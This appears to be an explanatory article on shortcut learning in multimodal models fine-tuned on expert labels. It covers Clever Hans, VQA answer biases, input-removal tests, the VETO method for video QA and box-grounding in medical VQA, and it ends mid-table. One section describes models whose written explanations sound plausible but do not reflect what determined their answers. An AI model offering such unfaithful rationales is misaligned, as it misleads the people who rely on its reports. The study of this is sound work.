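# Shortcut Learning in Multimodal Models Fine-Tuned on Expert Labels, and What It Means for Transparency

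## What shortcut learning is and how fine-tuning on labels allows it

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model reaches the right answers through a cue that merely accompanies them in its training data. For example, a program that sorts photographs of farm animals may identify cows by the grass under them, because most photographed cows stand on grass. It uses the grass as a shortcut instead of relying on the animal's shape, as its designers intended. The program will do well on more pictures of pastures but badly on a picture of a cow on a beach. Researchers call this kind of difference between a model's training data and the data it is later given a distribution shift.

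Multimodal models take in images, video or audio as well as text, and answer in text. *TopoPerception* (Zhou, Zheng and Zhao, 2025) describes the usual design for images. A visual encoder turns the picture into a sequence of numerical vectors, a small projection module converts these into a form the language model accepts, and the language model produces an answer from the converted vectors and the words of the question. The language model has normally had long training on text alone before the encoder is attached, so it already strongly associates certain answers with certain questions. The encoder may also lose visual detail. A shortcut can be in the text (a phrasing that usually goes with "yes") or in the image (the grass).

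### Clever Hans and the tennis question

The standard early example of shortcut learning is Clever Hans, a horse shown in Germany in the early 1900s who tapped out answers to sums with his hoof. A commission that examined him in 1904 found no trickery. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Pfungst describes tests in which he controlled who knew the answer. When Hans had to tap the number on a card, he was right in 98% of 42 tests if the questioner knew the number, but in only 8% of 49 tests if nobody present could see the card. In tests with large blinders, he was right in 89% of the 56 where he could see the questioner and 6% of the 35 where he could not. Questioners were unknowingly jerking their heads up very slightly when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped tapping when they did.

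A century later the same thing turned up in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about photographs. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot et al., 2016) examined the most widely used dataset of the time, whose answers came from crowd workers. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of questions that began "What sport is". Always answering "yes" to questions that began "Do you see a" scored 87%, because people had written the questions while looking at the image and tended to ask about things in it. A model that received only the question reached 48.2% accuracy, compared with 60.4% for the best model that also received the image. Crowd workers then found a second, similar image with a different answer for as many questions as possible. The best model, trained on the old data, fell to 54.2% on the new set.

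Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues proposed a common definition for cases like these, which had been reported across the field, in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically, where the intended rule would still work. The word is now also commonly used for the cue that the rule relies on. One of their examples is a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan. It could score reasonably well by combining the hospital with the local pneumonia rate, but it did much worse on scans from new hospitals.

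### What a label records, and what the loss measures

Developers often adapt a general multimodal model to a specialist job by supervised fine-tuning, in which they train it further on examples from the job until it reproduces the target outputs. In label-only fine-tuning, each target output is only a label, meaning the answer recorded as correct. An expert label is one that a trained professional has assigned.

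Such a label records an expert's conclusion but not how she reached it. "Malignant" does not show which part of the lesion the dermatologist looked at, what she ruled out, or whether she also felt the skin and knew the patient's history. Some of what led to the label may not be in the image. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. That judgment may have used information the photograph lacks. If so, the most accurate possible predictor on those data has to use the ink, even though there will be no ink when the program is used before a doctor has examined the patient. The labelers' expertise, if anything, made this worse, because their ink marks put their conclusions into the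 images.

Write x for the input (image and question), y for the label, and p for the probability the model assigns. Label-only fine-tuning minimises, on average over the training examples,

−log p(y | x).

If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, this loss is about 0.11; at 0.5 it is about 0.69. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss. The loss depends only on the probability given to the correct label, not on how the model arrived at it. Two models that give identical probabilities on every training example therefore have identical losses, even if one uses the lesion and the other uses the ink. A test set drawn at random from the same collection does not distinguish them either, because the ink appears there too.

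The main alternative adds a rationale r, a written reason for the answer, ahead of the label:

−log p(r | x) − log p(y | x, r).

By the chain rule of probability, the sum is −log p(r, y | x), the loss for the whole written passage. If the dermatologist wrote that the border is irregular on the left side, a model that gives those words a low probability now incurs a higher loss, even when its label is right. This provides more supervision about perception than a label alone. But during training the model receives the expert's r before it predicts y, and a good rationale often reveals the label. The model then learns little about the image from the label term, and nearly all the perceptual learning has to come from p(r | x). Where experts write in stock phrases, a cue that predicts the label will also predict most of the phrases.

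*Apertus 1.5* (2026), which documents a family of openly released models, shows that the two kinds of training can differ only in whether the examples include reasoning traces. Its developers fine-tuned once with traces and once without, using the same 7.4 million examples from a general mixture of text and multimodal data, with the same prompts, inputs and visible answers. The traces raised the volume of training text from 19.6 to 27.5 billion tokens (word fragments). In some of the later cases, which come from specialist domains, training on rationales made models worse.

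### When the cue beats the signal

Suppose two labels are equally common. In the training data, a background cue matches the label in 95% of cases. Reading the true signal, such as the lesion itself, gives the right label in 90%, because the signal is faint and experts make mistakes. The cue's errors and the signal's errors are independent. A new clinic then uses the model, but there the cue matches the label in only 50% of cases, so it carries no information. The table gives accuracy and average loss for three models, each with the best probabilities that the training data support.

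| Model relies on | Training accuracy | Training loss | Accuracy in new setting | Loss in new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue only | 95% | 0.20 | 50% | 1.52 |
| Signal only | 90% | 0.33 | 90% | 0.33 |
| Both, optimally combined | 95% | 0.12 | 50% | 0.79 |

Training favours the cue reader over the signal reader on both measures. In the new clinic, the cue reader's accuracy drops to 50%, while the signal reader's stays at 90%. The cue reader's loss is more than twice the 0.69 it would get by giving each label a 50% probability, because it remains 95% confident in its answers but is wrong half the time.

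The combined model in the bottom row shows that thorough training doesn't cure the problem. Log loss rewards the model for using the signal as well as the cue, but whenever the two disagree, the training data favour the cue by about 68 to 32. The model therefore gives exactly the same answers as the cue reader, both in training and in the new clinic, and uses the signal only to judge its confidence better.

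D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of case a structural failure, because a predictor that used only the right evidence would score worse on the training data than one that used the wrong rule. Visual question answering provides a real example. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) introduced new splits of two existing datasets in which the usual answer to each type of question changes between training and test, so a model can no longer score well by giving a stock answer such as "white" to questions that begin "what color is the".

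If the cue and the signal in this example both matched the label in every training case, a model could reach the same accuracy and loss using either one, and no amount of further data from the same source would change this. D'Amour and colleagues call such a training procedure underspecified because it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. In their experiments, changing only the random seed produced models that relied on different shortcuts.

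When two features predict the label equally well, something other than the data determines which one a model learns, and it is often how easy each is to learn. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where each shape always appeared in the same two corners. Shape and location predicted the label equally well, but the network learned location and fell to random guessing once the shapes moved. They attribute this partly to the usual classification loss, which does little to drive further learning once a network has found a simple rule that works. The starting model also matters. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained robot-control models on demonstrations of two simulated tasks, each filmed from a different viewpoint, so a model could identify the task from the camera angle and ignore the written instruction.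 One small model showed no shortcut behaviour, while the same design with a different pretrained vision-language component showed a great deal on the same data.

### LoRA and reward-based training

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a common way to fine-tune models in experiments with less compute. Each layer of a model multiplies its input by a large matrix of weights W. LoRA freezes W and learns a correction BA, the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one, so the layer computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank (the narrow dimension) of 16, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA limits how the weights can change but leaves the loss the same. When Shin, Kim and Kim (2026) used LoRA at this rank on video models in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuning still added a route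 to the answer that bypasses the video.

Reward-based training replaces the fixed target with a score. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, perhaps eight. A program scores each one, for instance 1 if the final label is correct and 0 otherwise. The method subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

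advantage of answer i = (score i − mean score) / standard deviation of scores.

An update then makes the words of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable, with limits on how much the model can change in one step. The model writes its own answers and reasons, so nobody needs to write rationales. But a score for the final label, like the label-only loss, ignores how the model reached that label. In the worked example, the average reward is 0.95 for the cue reader and 0.90 for the signal reader. Only a reward that also checks the reasons or the evidence could favor the signal reader, and whether it does depends on how good that check is.

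### What taking the input away can show

Researchers can't tell from the loss or an ordinary test set whether a model is using the evidence or a shortcut, so they alter the input. In an input-removal test, they remove, blank or swap the image, video or sound and check whether the model's answers change.

The simplest control is to remove everything but the text. If a model still beats chance, the question and answer options must carry some information about the label, and the model can exploit it. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) applied several such controls to a panel of proprietary and open models that take in video and sound, using questions with four options. With text alone, the models scored 9 to 23 percentage points above the 25% expected from guessing, and 16 points above it on average. With all inputs present, they scored about 45 to 55 points above guessing. With only the four options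 shown, they scored just under 30%, so little of the effect came from the wording of the options alone.

A text-only score shows that answers can be predicted from the text, but a model may not predict them that way when it also has the image. Subtracting 16 from 50 therefore doesn't show that the remaining 34 points are perception. *PragMatch* (Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh, 2026) illustrates this with a test of sarcasm in captioned images, built partly from an existing labelled dataset and partly from constructed captions. A small text classifier trained on the captions alone got 99.6% of items right. The four multimodal models tested had no such training on the set, and the best managed 74.2% at telling sarcastic captions from mismatched ones. The dataset contained a text shortcut that those models had not learned, though fine-tuning on it would very likely have taught them.

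A rise in text-only accuracy is not always a fault. Shin and colleagues point out that a model which learns how common each answer is, and combines that with what the video shows, is doing what it was trained to do. They see a problem when the regularity holds only in the training set, or when the model relies on it instead of the visual evidence. Detecting either problem requires comparing text-only accuracy with accuracy on the full input under a distribution shift.

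The opposite result, a fall to chance without the image, shows only that the model needs something from the image. In the worked example, blanking the picture removes both the cue and the signal, so the model that reads the cue and the model that reads the signal both fall to chance. In *CHIMERA*, Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025) describe a subtler version in tests on diagrams. A model may use the picture only to recognise what the diagram is about, then answer from facts it memorised in earlier training. They call this knowledge recall, and use "Clever Hans" only for cases where the wording of the question is enough to answer it.

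One practical advantage of blanking an image over removing it is that the model still receives an image of the usual size in the usual place. But a grey rectangle is also a strange input, and a drop in accuracy might be due to its strangeness. Pfungst had the same worry about the blinders he used on Hans, but Hans still did well wearing them whenever the questioner stepped into view. (Smaller blinders let Hans peer round the edge, and Pfungst would have reached the wrong conclusion with them if he had counted every doubtful trial as "not seen".) *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check. An image editor removes one object from a photograph, and as a control the same editor processes the photograph with instructions to change nothing. Removing the object changed the models' answers more than the editing alone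 did.

Swapping is the most informative of these tests when the experimenter can make the cue and the evidence support different answers. Goyal and colleagues did this with paired images that have different correct answers to the same question, so a model that uses only the question must get one wrong. Gerigk and colleagues crossed camera angles with instructions and counted how often the robot attempted the task that matched the angle. In the worked example, a benign-looking lesion on a background associated with "malignant" would show whether the model was relying on the lesion or the background. Swapping in a random image is less informative because it changes the cue and the evidence together. Even a careful swap tests only the cues that the experimenter thought to vary.

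### Using evidence, pointing to it, describing it

A model uses a piece of evidence if its answer would change when that evidence changes. Being able to point to the evidence, by drawing a box round a region or naming a moment in a video, is different from using it. Linking an answer to a specific part of the input in this way is called grounding. A model could draw a perfect box round a lesion on request and still base its diagnosis on the ink. Describing the evidence truthfully is also different from using it, because a sentence such as "the border is irregular" can be true of the image and have had no influence on the answer.

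A model may be able to read a signal and still not use it. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) studied models that judge sentiment from a speaker's words, voice and face, on clips that three annotators had validated. The models were right on 90–98% of clips where all the channels agreed, but on only 17–59% of clips where the channels conflicted. With the text removed, the same models got 63–87% of the conflicting clips right. They could therefore use the information in voice and face, but the words overrode it when the text was included.

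Similarly, a model's explanation of its answer can differ from what influenced that answer. *Counterfactual Tests* measured how far removing one object shifted a model's probabilities over the possible answers, and checked whether the model's written explanation mentioned that object. Across eight open models, tested as released, explanations did not reliably mention the objects whose removal caused large shifts. They could leave out an object whose removal changed the prediction a great deal, and mention one whose removal hardly changed it. Explanations written after the answer matched the shifts better than reasoning written before it, which is the reverse of what one might expect if the reasoning produced the answer. The measurements are somewhat noisy. In a manual audit of 141 examples, the edit and its description were correct in 88%, and the detection of mentions was correct in 92%.

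The usual terms for this difference are plausible and faithful. An explanation is plausible if a person finds it convincing or if it matches what an expert would say. It is faithful if it names what actually determined the model's answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on keeping the two apart. They gave the example of a text generator that learns to explain a model's decisions from explanations people wrote. The generator learns to produce plausible explanations, but nothing guarantees that they are faithful. The same objection applies to the rationale loss above, because it compares the model's words with the expert's words and never with the model's own computation. The label term is also still conditioned on x, so the model can predict the label directly from the image without relying on the rationale.

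Asking experts whether a model's reasons look right therefore does not test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with convincing reasons that played no part in the prediction.

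Researchers can test faithfulness by altering the input and checking whether the explanation mentions what mattered, as in the object-removal test, or by altering the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) separately scores whether a rationale is consistent with the decision, whether it is grounded in the image, and whether the decision is sensitive to it, and these measures need not agree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that the available proxies rest on different assumptions and can give different results for different tasks and models, and it treats how to validate faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg had expected perfect faithfulness to be out of reach, and recommended asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model,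 task and range of inputs.

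## Video question answering: accuracy rises, and so does accuracy without the video

Fine-tuning a model on questions about videos usually raises its accuracy on similar questions. Shin and colleagues tested whether it also raises accuracy when the model gets the same questions without the video. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly released model with about seven billion parameters, on some 57,000 multiple-choice questions about short clips. Afterwards, the model answered far more questions correctly both with the video and without it. They also proposed a training method called VETO (Video-Evidence Training via Orthogonal projection), which keeps nearly all of the improvement with the video and prevents most of the improvement without it.

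### Questions made from action templates

The clips come from a dataset called Something-Something. For its first version, described in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017) asked crowd workers to film clips to fit captions instead of captioning existing clips. Each worker picked a template such as "Dropping [something] into [something]", acted it out with objects they chose, and typed in the objects' names. Goyal and colleagues warned that networks could "cheat" by recognising the object in a single frame and guessing the action from hand position or camera shake. To make this harder, they had workers film groups of similar actions, including pretended ones.

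Shin and colleagues used 47 of the 174 templates in the second version, sorted into 16 families. Templates in a family share the same objects and setting and differ only in how the action unfolds. Each clip became one question, in which the correct option was the clip's own template and the wrong options were mostly other templates from its family, filled in with the clip's objects. For a clip of someone pushing a mug, the options would be pushing it from left to right, pushing it from right to left, and pulling it in either direction. The training target was only the letter of the correct option, so this was label-only fine-tuning.

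Before training, they used blind filtering to try to remove every question that could be answered from the text alone. They gave the original model each question and its options three times without the video, reordering the options each time, and discarded the question if the model was right all three times. Random guessing among four options would be right all three times once in 64 tries. The filter removed 10.4% of the training questions and 10.7% of the evaluation questions. On the remaining evaluation questions, the original model got 19.3% right from the text alone. That is below the 25.7% expected from guessing, because the filter had removed questions that the model guessed correctly from the text.

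### What fine-tuning added

The table gives the model's accuracy before and after fine-tuning, on Something-Something and on Perception Test, a benchmark with different videos, questions and options.

| Test set | Model | With video | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something | Original | 49.1% | 19.3% |
| Something-Something | Fine-tuned | 89.6% | 49.8% |
| Perception Test | Original | 61.1% | 21.3% |
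| Perception Test | Fine-tuned | 61.1% | 38.3% |

On Something-Something, the fine-tuned model could answer half the questions without the video, although the filter had removed every question that the original model reliably answered that way. Text-only accuracy was already far above chance after the first epoch (one pass through the training data), so stopping early would not have avoided the problem. It was also far above chance after training on only 1,000 questions, and it grew with more data. Text-only accuracy rose by at least 20 points in all seven models that Shin and colleagues fine-tuned, which had up to 32 billion parameters.

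Blind filtering fails because it removes only the questions a model can already answer from the text, and leaves those it could learn to answer that way. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They trained a language model on the text of some of a benchmark's questions and tested it on the rest. On VSI-Bench, which uses template-made questions about space and objects in videos, training raised the model's score without visual input from 24.7 to 42.7. One regularity it could learn was that the answer to more than half of the counting questions was "2". Testing only the untrained model would have missed much of this. Before training, the model scored about the same on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions as on MMStar, whose makers had selected questions that need the image, but training added 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions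 and only 5.4 on MMStar.

Brown and colleagues also fine-tuned a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the video and from 25.9 to 44.7 without it. The pattern in Something-Something is similar.

Shin and colleagues do not identify the regularities their model learned, but one may come from how they built the questions. Eight of the 16 families contain only two templates, so to get four options they added two wrong ones from related families. The added options are never correct for those questions, and a model that learned to ignore them would have only two left to choose from. These families supply 43% of the evaluation questions, so this rule alone would raise text-only accuracy to about 36%. The model could also have learned that some templates are more common than others, or that some objects suggest an action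 (one template is "falling like a feather or paper"). The position of the correct option does not seem to matter, since reshuffling the options in every epoch still gave a text-only accuracy of 49.4%.

Filtering can still be worth doing. *Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) took a widely used training set of image and video questions, removed the 31% that GPT-5-mini could answer from the text, and used reward-based training on the rest. With 64 frames per video, the resulting model averaged 59.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 57.2% for the original model and 53.3% for a model trained on the full set. The full-set model was an existing one, Video-R1, so the data may not be the only difference. These scores also measure accuracy with the video, which can rise even as a model learns a new text shortcut, as the Something-Something result shows.

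### Why the flat score on Perception Test is worse

On Something-Something, accuracy with the video rose by 40.5 points and text-only accuracy by 30.5, so the model had become better at using the clips as well as at answering without them. A developer who expected only questions of this kind might accept the shortcut. On Perception Test, text-only accuracy rose by 17 points, but accuracy with the video did not rise.

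A text shortcut is hard to find in *Perception Test* because the same question, with the same options, can have different correct answers for different videos. Pătrăucean, Smaira and colleagues (2023) wrote scripts for short scenes, with several variations of each, and had about 100 participants film them. They wrote the questions themselves, and crowd annotators supplied the answers.

Shin and colleagues conclude that the shortcut had replaced some of the information the model previously took from the video. To test this further, they kept the video in the input but blocked the attention links through which the text positions read it. On Perception Test, the original model still correctly answered 25% of the questions it had gotten right before the block, compared with 46% for the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model could therefore produce a larger share of its correct answers without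 the video. On Something-Something, the block cut the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 89.6% to 49.5%, almost exactly its text-only score.

However, fine-tuning could have produced about 12 points of the 17-point rise just by scrambling the model's guesses, without teaching it any rule that carries over. The original model scored only 21.3% because the filter removed the questions it guessed correctly. Perception Test questions have three options, so random guessing would score 33.3%, only five points below the fine-tuned model's 38.3%. The flat accuracy with the video does not depend on this argument, but it averages gains and losses. For instance, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 75.0% on questions about semantics and rose from 41.5% to 45.0% on questions about memory.

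An experiment on images gives more direct evidence that a model can fail to learn to use images when it can get the answers from text. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) trained two groups of models on the same scenes with the same reward, but gave one group captions that also contained the answers. When tested with the image alone, the models trained with captions had gained 0.120 on the main score, while those trained without captions had gained 0.323.

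### Is a learned prior a fault?

One could object that the fine-tuned model is reasoning exactly as it should. In Bayesian terms, the text of a question supplies a prior, meaning how probable each answer is before anyone watches the video, and the video then updates it:

p(answer | text, video) ∝ p(answer | text) × p(video | answer, text).

Suppose the text favours "opening" over "closing" by 80 to 20, but the clip is ten times more probable if the person is closing the box than if they are opening it. The combined probability of "closing" is then 71%, so the model should answer "closing" despite the prior from the text. If the clip is blurry and only twice as probable under "closing", the model should answer "opening". Using the prior this way raises accuracy and lowers the training loss. High text-only accuracy would then be a sign of a well-informed prior.

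Shin and colleagues reply that a prior is useful only where the regularity behind it holds. The original model already had expectations about which actions usually go with which objects, and those apply fairly widely. Fine-tuning added a prior based on a regularity in one dataset's questions and options. When questions are written differently, that prior pulls the model toward answers for no good reason. In the blurry-clip example, an 80-to-20 prior learned from option wording would still produce "opening", and the model would be wrong whenever the weak visual evidence was right.

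Results from VETO also suggest that the new prior contributes little to accuracy with the video. A model trained with VETO reached 89.2% on Something-Something with the video, only 0.4 points below ordinary fine-tuning, but 25.3% from the text alone. If the prior were important, removing most of it should have lowered the first figure by more.

The models' confidence is also relevant to the objection. Shin and colleagues measured the entropy of the probabilities over the options, which is zero when one option gets all the probability and about 1.39 when four options are equally likely. On Something-Something, the fine-tuned model's entropy averaged 0.22 from the text alone, although it was wrong half the time. A calibrated model, whose confidence matches how often it is right, would average at least −ln 0.498, or about 0.70, at that accuracy. A sound Bayesian would not be this confident,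 but the model had never trained without a video and may have kept the confidence it learned with one.

Perception Test with the video present avoids that complication. The fine-tuned model averaged 0.16 there, while a calibrated model with the same accuracy would average at least 0.49. The VETO model was also overconfident, averaging 0.20 when a calibrated model with its accuracy would average at least 0.44. The original model's average of 0.63 is compatible with good calibration. VETO therefore makes the model depend more on the video but does not make its confidence trustworthy on unfamiliar questions.

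### How VETO works

LoRA learns a correction BA for each weight matrix W. VETO restricts this correction so that it cannot respond to the kinds of internal signals that text produces on its own.

Before training, the original model processes 400 questions and their answer options without any video. The method records the vectors entering each layer that LoRA will modify, at every text position. The questions don't need labels and aren't used for training.

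The next step is to find the directions in which those vectors mostly lie. The method puts the n recorded vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix H and computes

C = HHᵀ / n.

The eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues are the directions along which the text-only vectors are largest. VETO keeps just enough of them to cover 95% of the vectors' total squared length, or energy. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this takes an average of 250 directions per layer, about 7% of the dimensions.

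With these directions as the columns of U, the matrix P = I − UUᵀ removes the part of any vector that lies along them. After every training step, VETO replaces A with AP. For any input u made up only of the text directions, this gives

(W + BAP)u = Wu,

so the layer responds to u exactly as it did before fine-tuning.

Suppose, in two dimensions, that text-only vectors all lie along the first axis and that A is the row (3, 2). The projection changes A to (0, 2), so a text-only input of (5, 0) gets no correction. If the video changes the input to (5, 1), the projected A maps it to 2, which comes entirely from what the video added.

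Real activations separate less cleanly. With the video present, 88% of the energy at the text positions still lies in the blocked directions, compared with 95% without it. The remaining 12% was evidently enough for the model to learn the task. VETO lengthened training by only about 6%.

Shin and colleagues then tested the model on Perception Test and five other video benchmarks that it had not trained on, all filtered the same way. The last two columns show the gain in text-only accuracy over the original model, in points.

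| Benchmark | Original | Fine-tuned | VETO | Text-only rise, fine-tuned | Text-only rise, VETO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Test | 61.1% | 61.1% | 64.3% | 17.0 | 4.9 |
| Vinoground | 55.9% | 63.5% | 66.9% | 13.5 | 7.7 |
| AoTBench | 41.3% | 53.1% | 55.2% | 10.9 | 5.6 |
| MVBench | 58.0% | 56.5% | 58.0% | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| TVBench | 42.4% | 44.3% | 46.4% | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| TempCompass | 64.0% | 65.8% | 67.6% | 4.0 | 2.4 |

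VETO did better than ordinary fine-tuning on all six benchmarks, by 1.5 to 3.4 points. Ordinary fine-tuning still improved on the original model on four of them, by almost 12 points on AoTBench. The shortcut reduced the benefit of fine-tuning under distribution shift, but eliminated it only on Perception Test and MVBench.

When Shin and colleagues applied the projection only once, before training, the shortcut formed as usual. Applying it once after training removed most of the shortcut, but accuracy on Something-Something fell to 82.4%. As a control, they blocked the same number of random directions, which had almost no effect on accuracy or the shortcut, so the number of blocked directions does not explain VETO's effect. However, the random directions carry only about 7% of the energy, far less than the ones VETO blocks. The control therefore does not rule out the possibility that some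 of VETO's advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks comes from keeping the model closer to its original state in general. Blocking other directions with equally high energy would be a better test.

Methods that change the loss did worse on Something-Something. One that reduces the training signal where a text-only model already knows the answer cut the text-only rise from 30.5 to 13.3 points, but accuracy fell to 83.4%. A different approach comes from Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, who tracked an image model during general instruction tuning. The probability of the target responses rose almost as fast without the image as with it. (Much of a long response is wording that the text would predict anyway, so this is weaker evidence of a shortcut than a rise in multiple-choice accuracy.) They added a penalty proportional to

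|log p(y | q) − log p₀(y | q)|,

where q is the text of the request, y the target response and p₀ the model before tuning. Most of their benchmark scores improved slightly. Shin and colleagues did not include this penalty in their comparison.

VETO prevents every new use of the text within the blocked directions, including valid ones, so it could interfere with a specialist task that requires the model to learn what an unfamiliar term implies. It can also miss part of the shortcut. On the six unfamiliar benchmarks, roughly a fifth of the text-only energy lies outside the blocked directions, and text-only accuracy still rose somewhat on all six.

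VETO also does not control what the model learns from the video. The model could still rely on hand position or camera shake, the cues that worried the makers of Something-Something. A test that removes the video would not reveal this, because it removes those cues too. Shin and colleagues warn that VETO does not certify that a model reasons from the video.

### Template labels and expert labels

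The labels in Something-Something did not come from experts. Workers acted out a given caption, so the label is rarely in doubt and the clip normally contains the evidence for it. A doctor's label may be uncertain, and the evidence for it may not be in the video. In that respect, the model had favourable conditions for learning from the video, but it still learned a shortcut. However, templates also make the wording of the options unusually regular, which probably makes a text shortcut easier to learn. The 30-point rise is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with expert labels.

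Shin and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other datasets. Undergraduate students wrote the questions and answers for one of them, and fine-tuning on it raised text-only accuracy by 8.1 points and accuracy with the video by only 0.8. On the other, STAR, the rises were 11.6 and 2.6 points. Shin and colleagues describe both datasets as freely written, but Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) report in *STAR* that they used a program to generate its questions and answers from templates. So the effect does not require templates, although the evidence for this comes from a single dataset, where the effect was smaller. With VETO, text-only accuracy rose by 1.3 points on each dataset, and accuracy with the video was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning.

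Models can also answer many questions from the text alone in a specialist setting. *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026) tested models, without fine-tuning them, on questions about videos of dementia care. The four with the best text-only scores got 82% to 85% right without any frames, and adding the video improved none of their scores by more than 0.3 points. One of them, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 94% from the text alone on questions about a person's attributes, because the questions named the attribute. It scored 50%, which is chance, on questions about whether the caregiver had responded appropriately. An overall text-only score can therefore obscure which questions depend most on the video.

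## Medical images: better answers after fine-tuning, but no evidence for them

Fine-tuning on clinicians' answers can raise a model's scores while leaving it unable to point to anything in the image. In *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) found this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model that Shin and colleagues used for video. After label-only fine-tuning on questions about X-rays and other scans, the model answered far more questions correctly on one of two datasets, but it never drew a box when asked to locate an organ. Chen and colleagues did not test whether it had also stopped using the image. Other researchers have tested for this by removing or swapping medical images, but mostly with models that had reward-based training instead.

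### Who made the labels

The labels in both datasets come largely from clinicians, though not all of them were fully trained. For VQA-RAD, 15 volunteers, mostly medical students and clinical fellows, wrote questions about 315 images as if asking a colleague, and answered them (Lau, Gayen and colleagues, 2018, *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*). Because many were still in training, they also saw captions that expert radiologists had reviewed. Each question was supposed to be answerable from the image alone, but some answers may be based more on the caption than on what the volunteer could see in the image.

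Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2021) built *SLAKE* by having experienced physicians outline organs and diseases in 642 images. Doctors then picked questions from templates, which they could reword or replace. Liu and colleagues tried to prevent one text shortcut by balancing the answers. For example, they asked "Is this a study of the abdomen?" equally often about abdominal images and others. But they also made sure every answer in the test set appears in the training set, so a model can score higher by learning which answers are possible.

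### Four versions of one model

Chen and colleagues compared the original model with three fine-tuned versions, all trained on the same 7,765 questions and answers, 77% of them from SLAKE. The first version trained on nothing else. The second also trained on requests to locate organs, with the boxes shuffled so it could learn to write box coordinates but not where the organs were. The third trained on the same requests with the correct boxes, and these requests made up about 15% of its training examples.

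They then gave each version 418 requests such as "Locate the liver", and compared its boxes with the physicians' annotations using

overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box.

Two boxes of equal size that share half their area score 0.33. Always drawing the same box in the centre of the image scores 0.10.

| Training | SLAKE, open questions | SLAKE, closed questions | Overlap with true box |
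|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 37.2% | 64.6% | 0.111 |
| Answers only | 80.0% | 77.1% | no boxes |
| Answers and shuffled boxes | 80.3% | 79.7% | 0.021 |
| Answers and true boxes | 83.0% | 78.4% | 0.390 |

Closed questions have yes/no or single-word answers, and open ones ask for a description. The answers-only version produced no readable box for any of the 418 requests, while the shuffled-box version produced one every time. Almost half the test images had also appeared in the training data. On the others, the version trained on true boxes scored 0.360, well above the best system without such training (GPT-5.5, at 0.24). However, only 36% of its boxes on these new images reached an overlap of 0.5.

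The gain on open questions probably comes from the model's familiarity with SLAKE as well as better reading of images. On VQA-RAD, which supplied the other 23% of the training questions, answers-only training lowered the open score from 38.1% to 29.0% and left the closed score almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues think the model adopted SLAKE's answer style. Their scoring program matches words and synonyms, and they did not check it against human judgment, so a change of style could raise or lower the scores.

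Training with true boxes taught the model roughly where the organs are but had no clear effect on its answers to questions about them. A second answers-only run, with a different random seed, scored 83.0% and 80.1%, at least as good as the version with true boxes. The version with shuffled boxes also did about as well.

### What the missing boxes show

Chen and colleagues say answers-only training destroys the model's box evidence. This is true of its output, since a doctor who asks where the problem is gets a phrase such as "Left Lung" instead of a region to check. The loss would not show up on a leaderboard that scores only answers.

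But the original model had little ability to locate organs. Its overlap of 0.111 is barely better than that of the fixed central box. The answers-only version was trained for three passes on thousands of short verbal answers, so it is not surprising that it gives one when asked for coordinates. The shuffled-box version shows that practice with the format is enough to bring the boxes back, without any knowledge of where things are, which suggests that the answers-only version mainly lost the habit of answering with boxes.

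The missing boxes are therefore weak evidence about whether the model still used the image. It may have learned to read scans better and stopped writing coordinates, or it may have learned patterns in the questions, as the video model did. Chen and colleagues did not run an input-removal test on the fine-tuned versions, which could have helped distinguish these explanations.

The version trained on true boxes needs the same test, because its training did not require the answer to depend on the boxed region.

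### Cropping to the correct region

Chen and colleagues tested whether four commercial models, without further fine-tuning, would answer better when directed to the right part of an image. For 589 SLAKE questions about anatomy, they cropped the image to the annotated box and asked the question again. Accuracy on closed questions fell for all four models.

| Model | Full image | Cropped to the true box |
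|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 78.3% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 72.7% | 64.3% |
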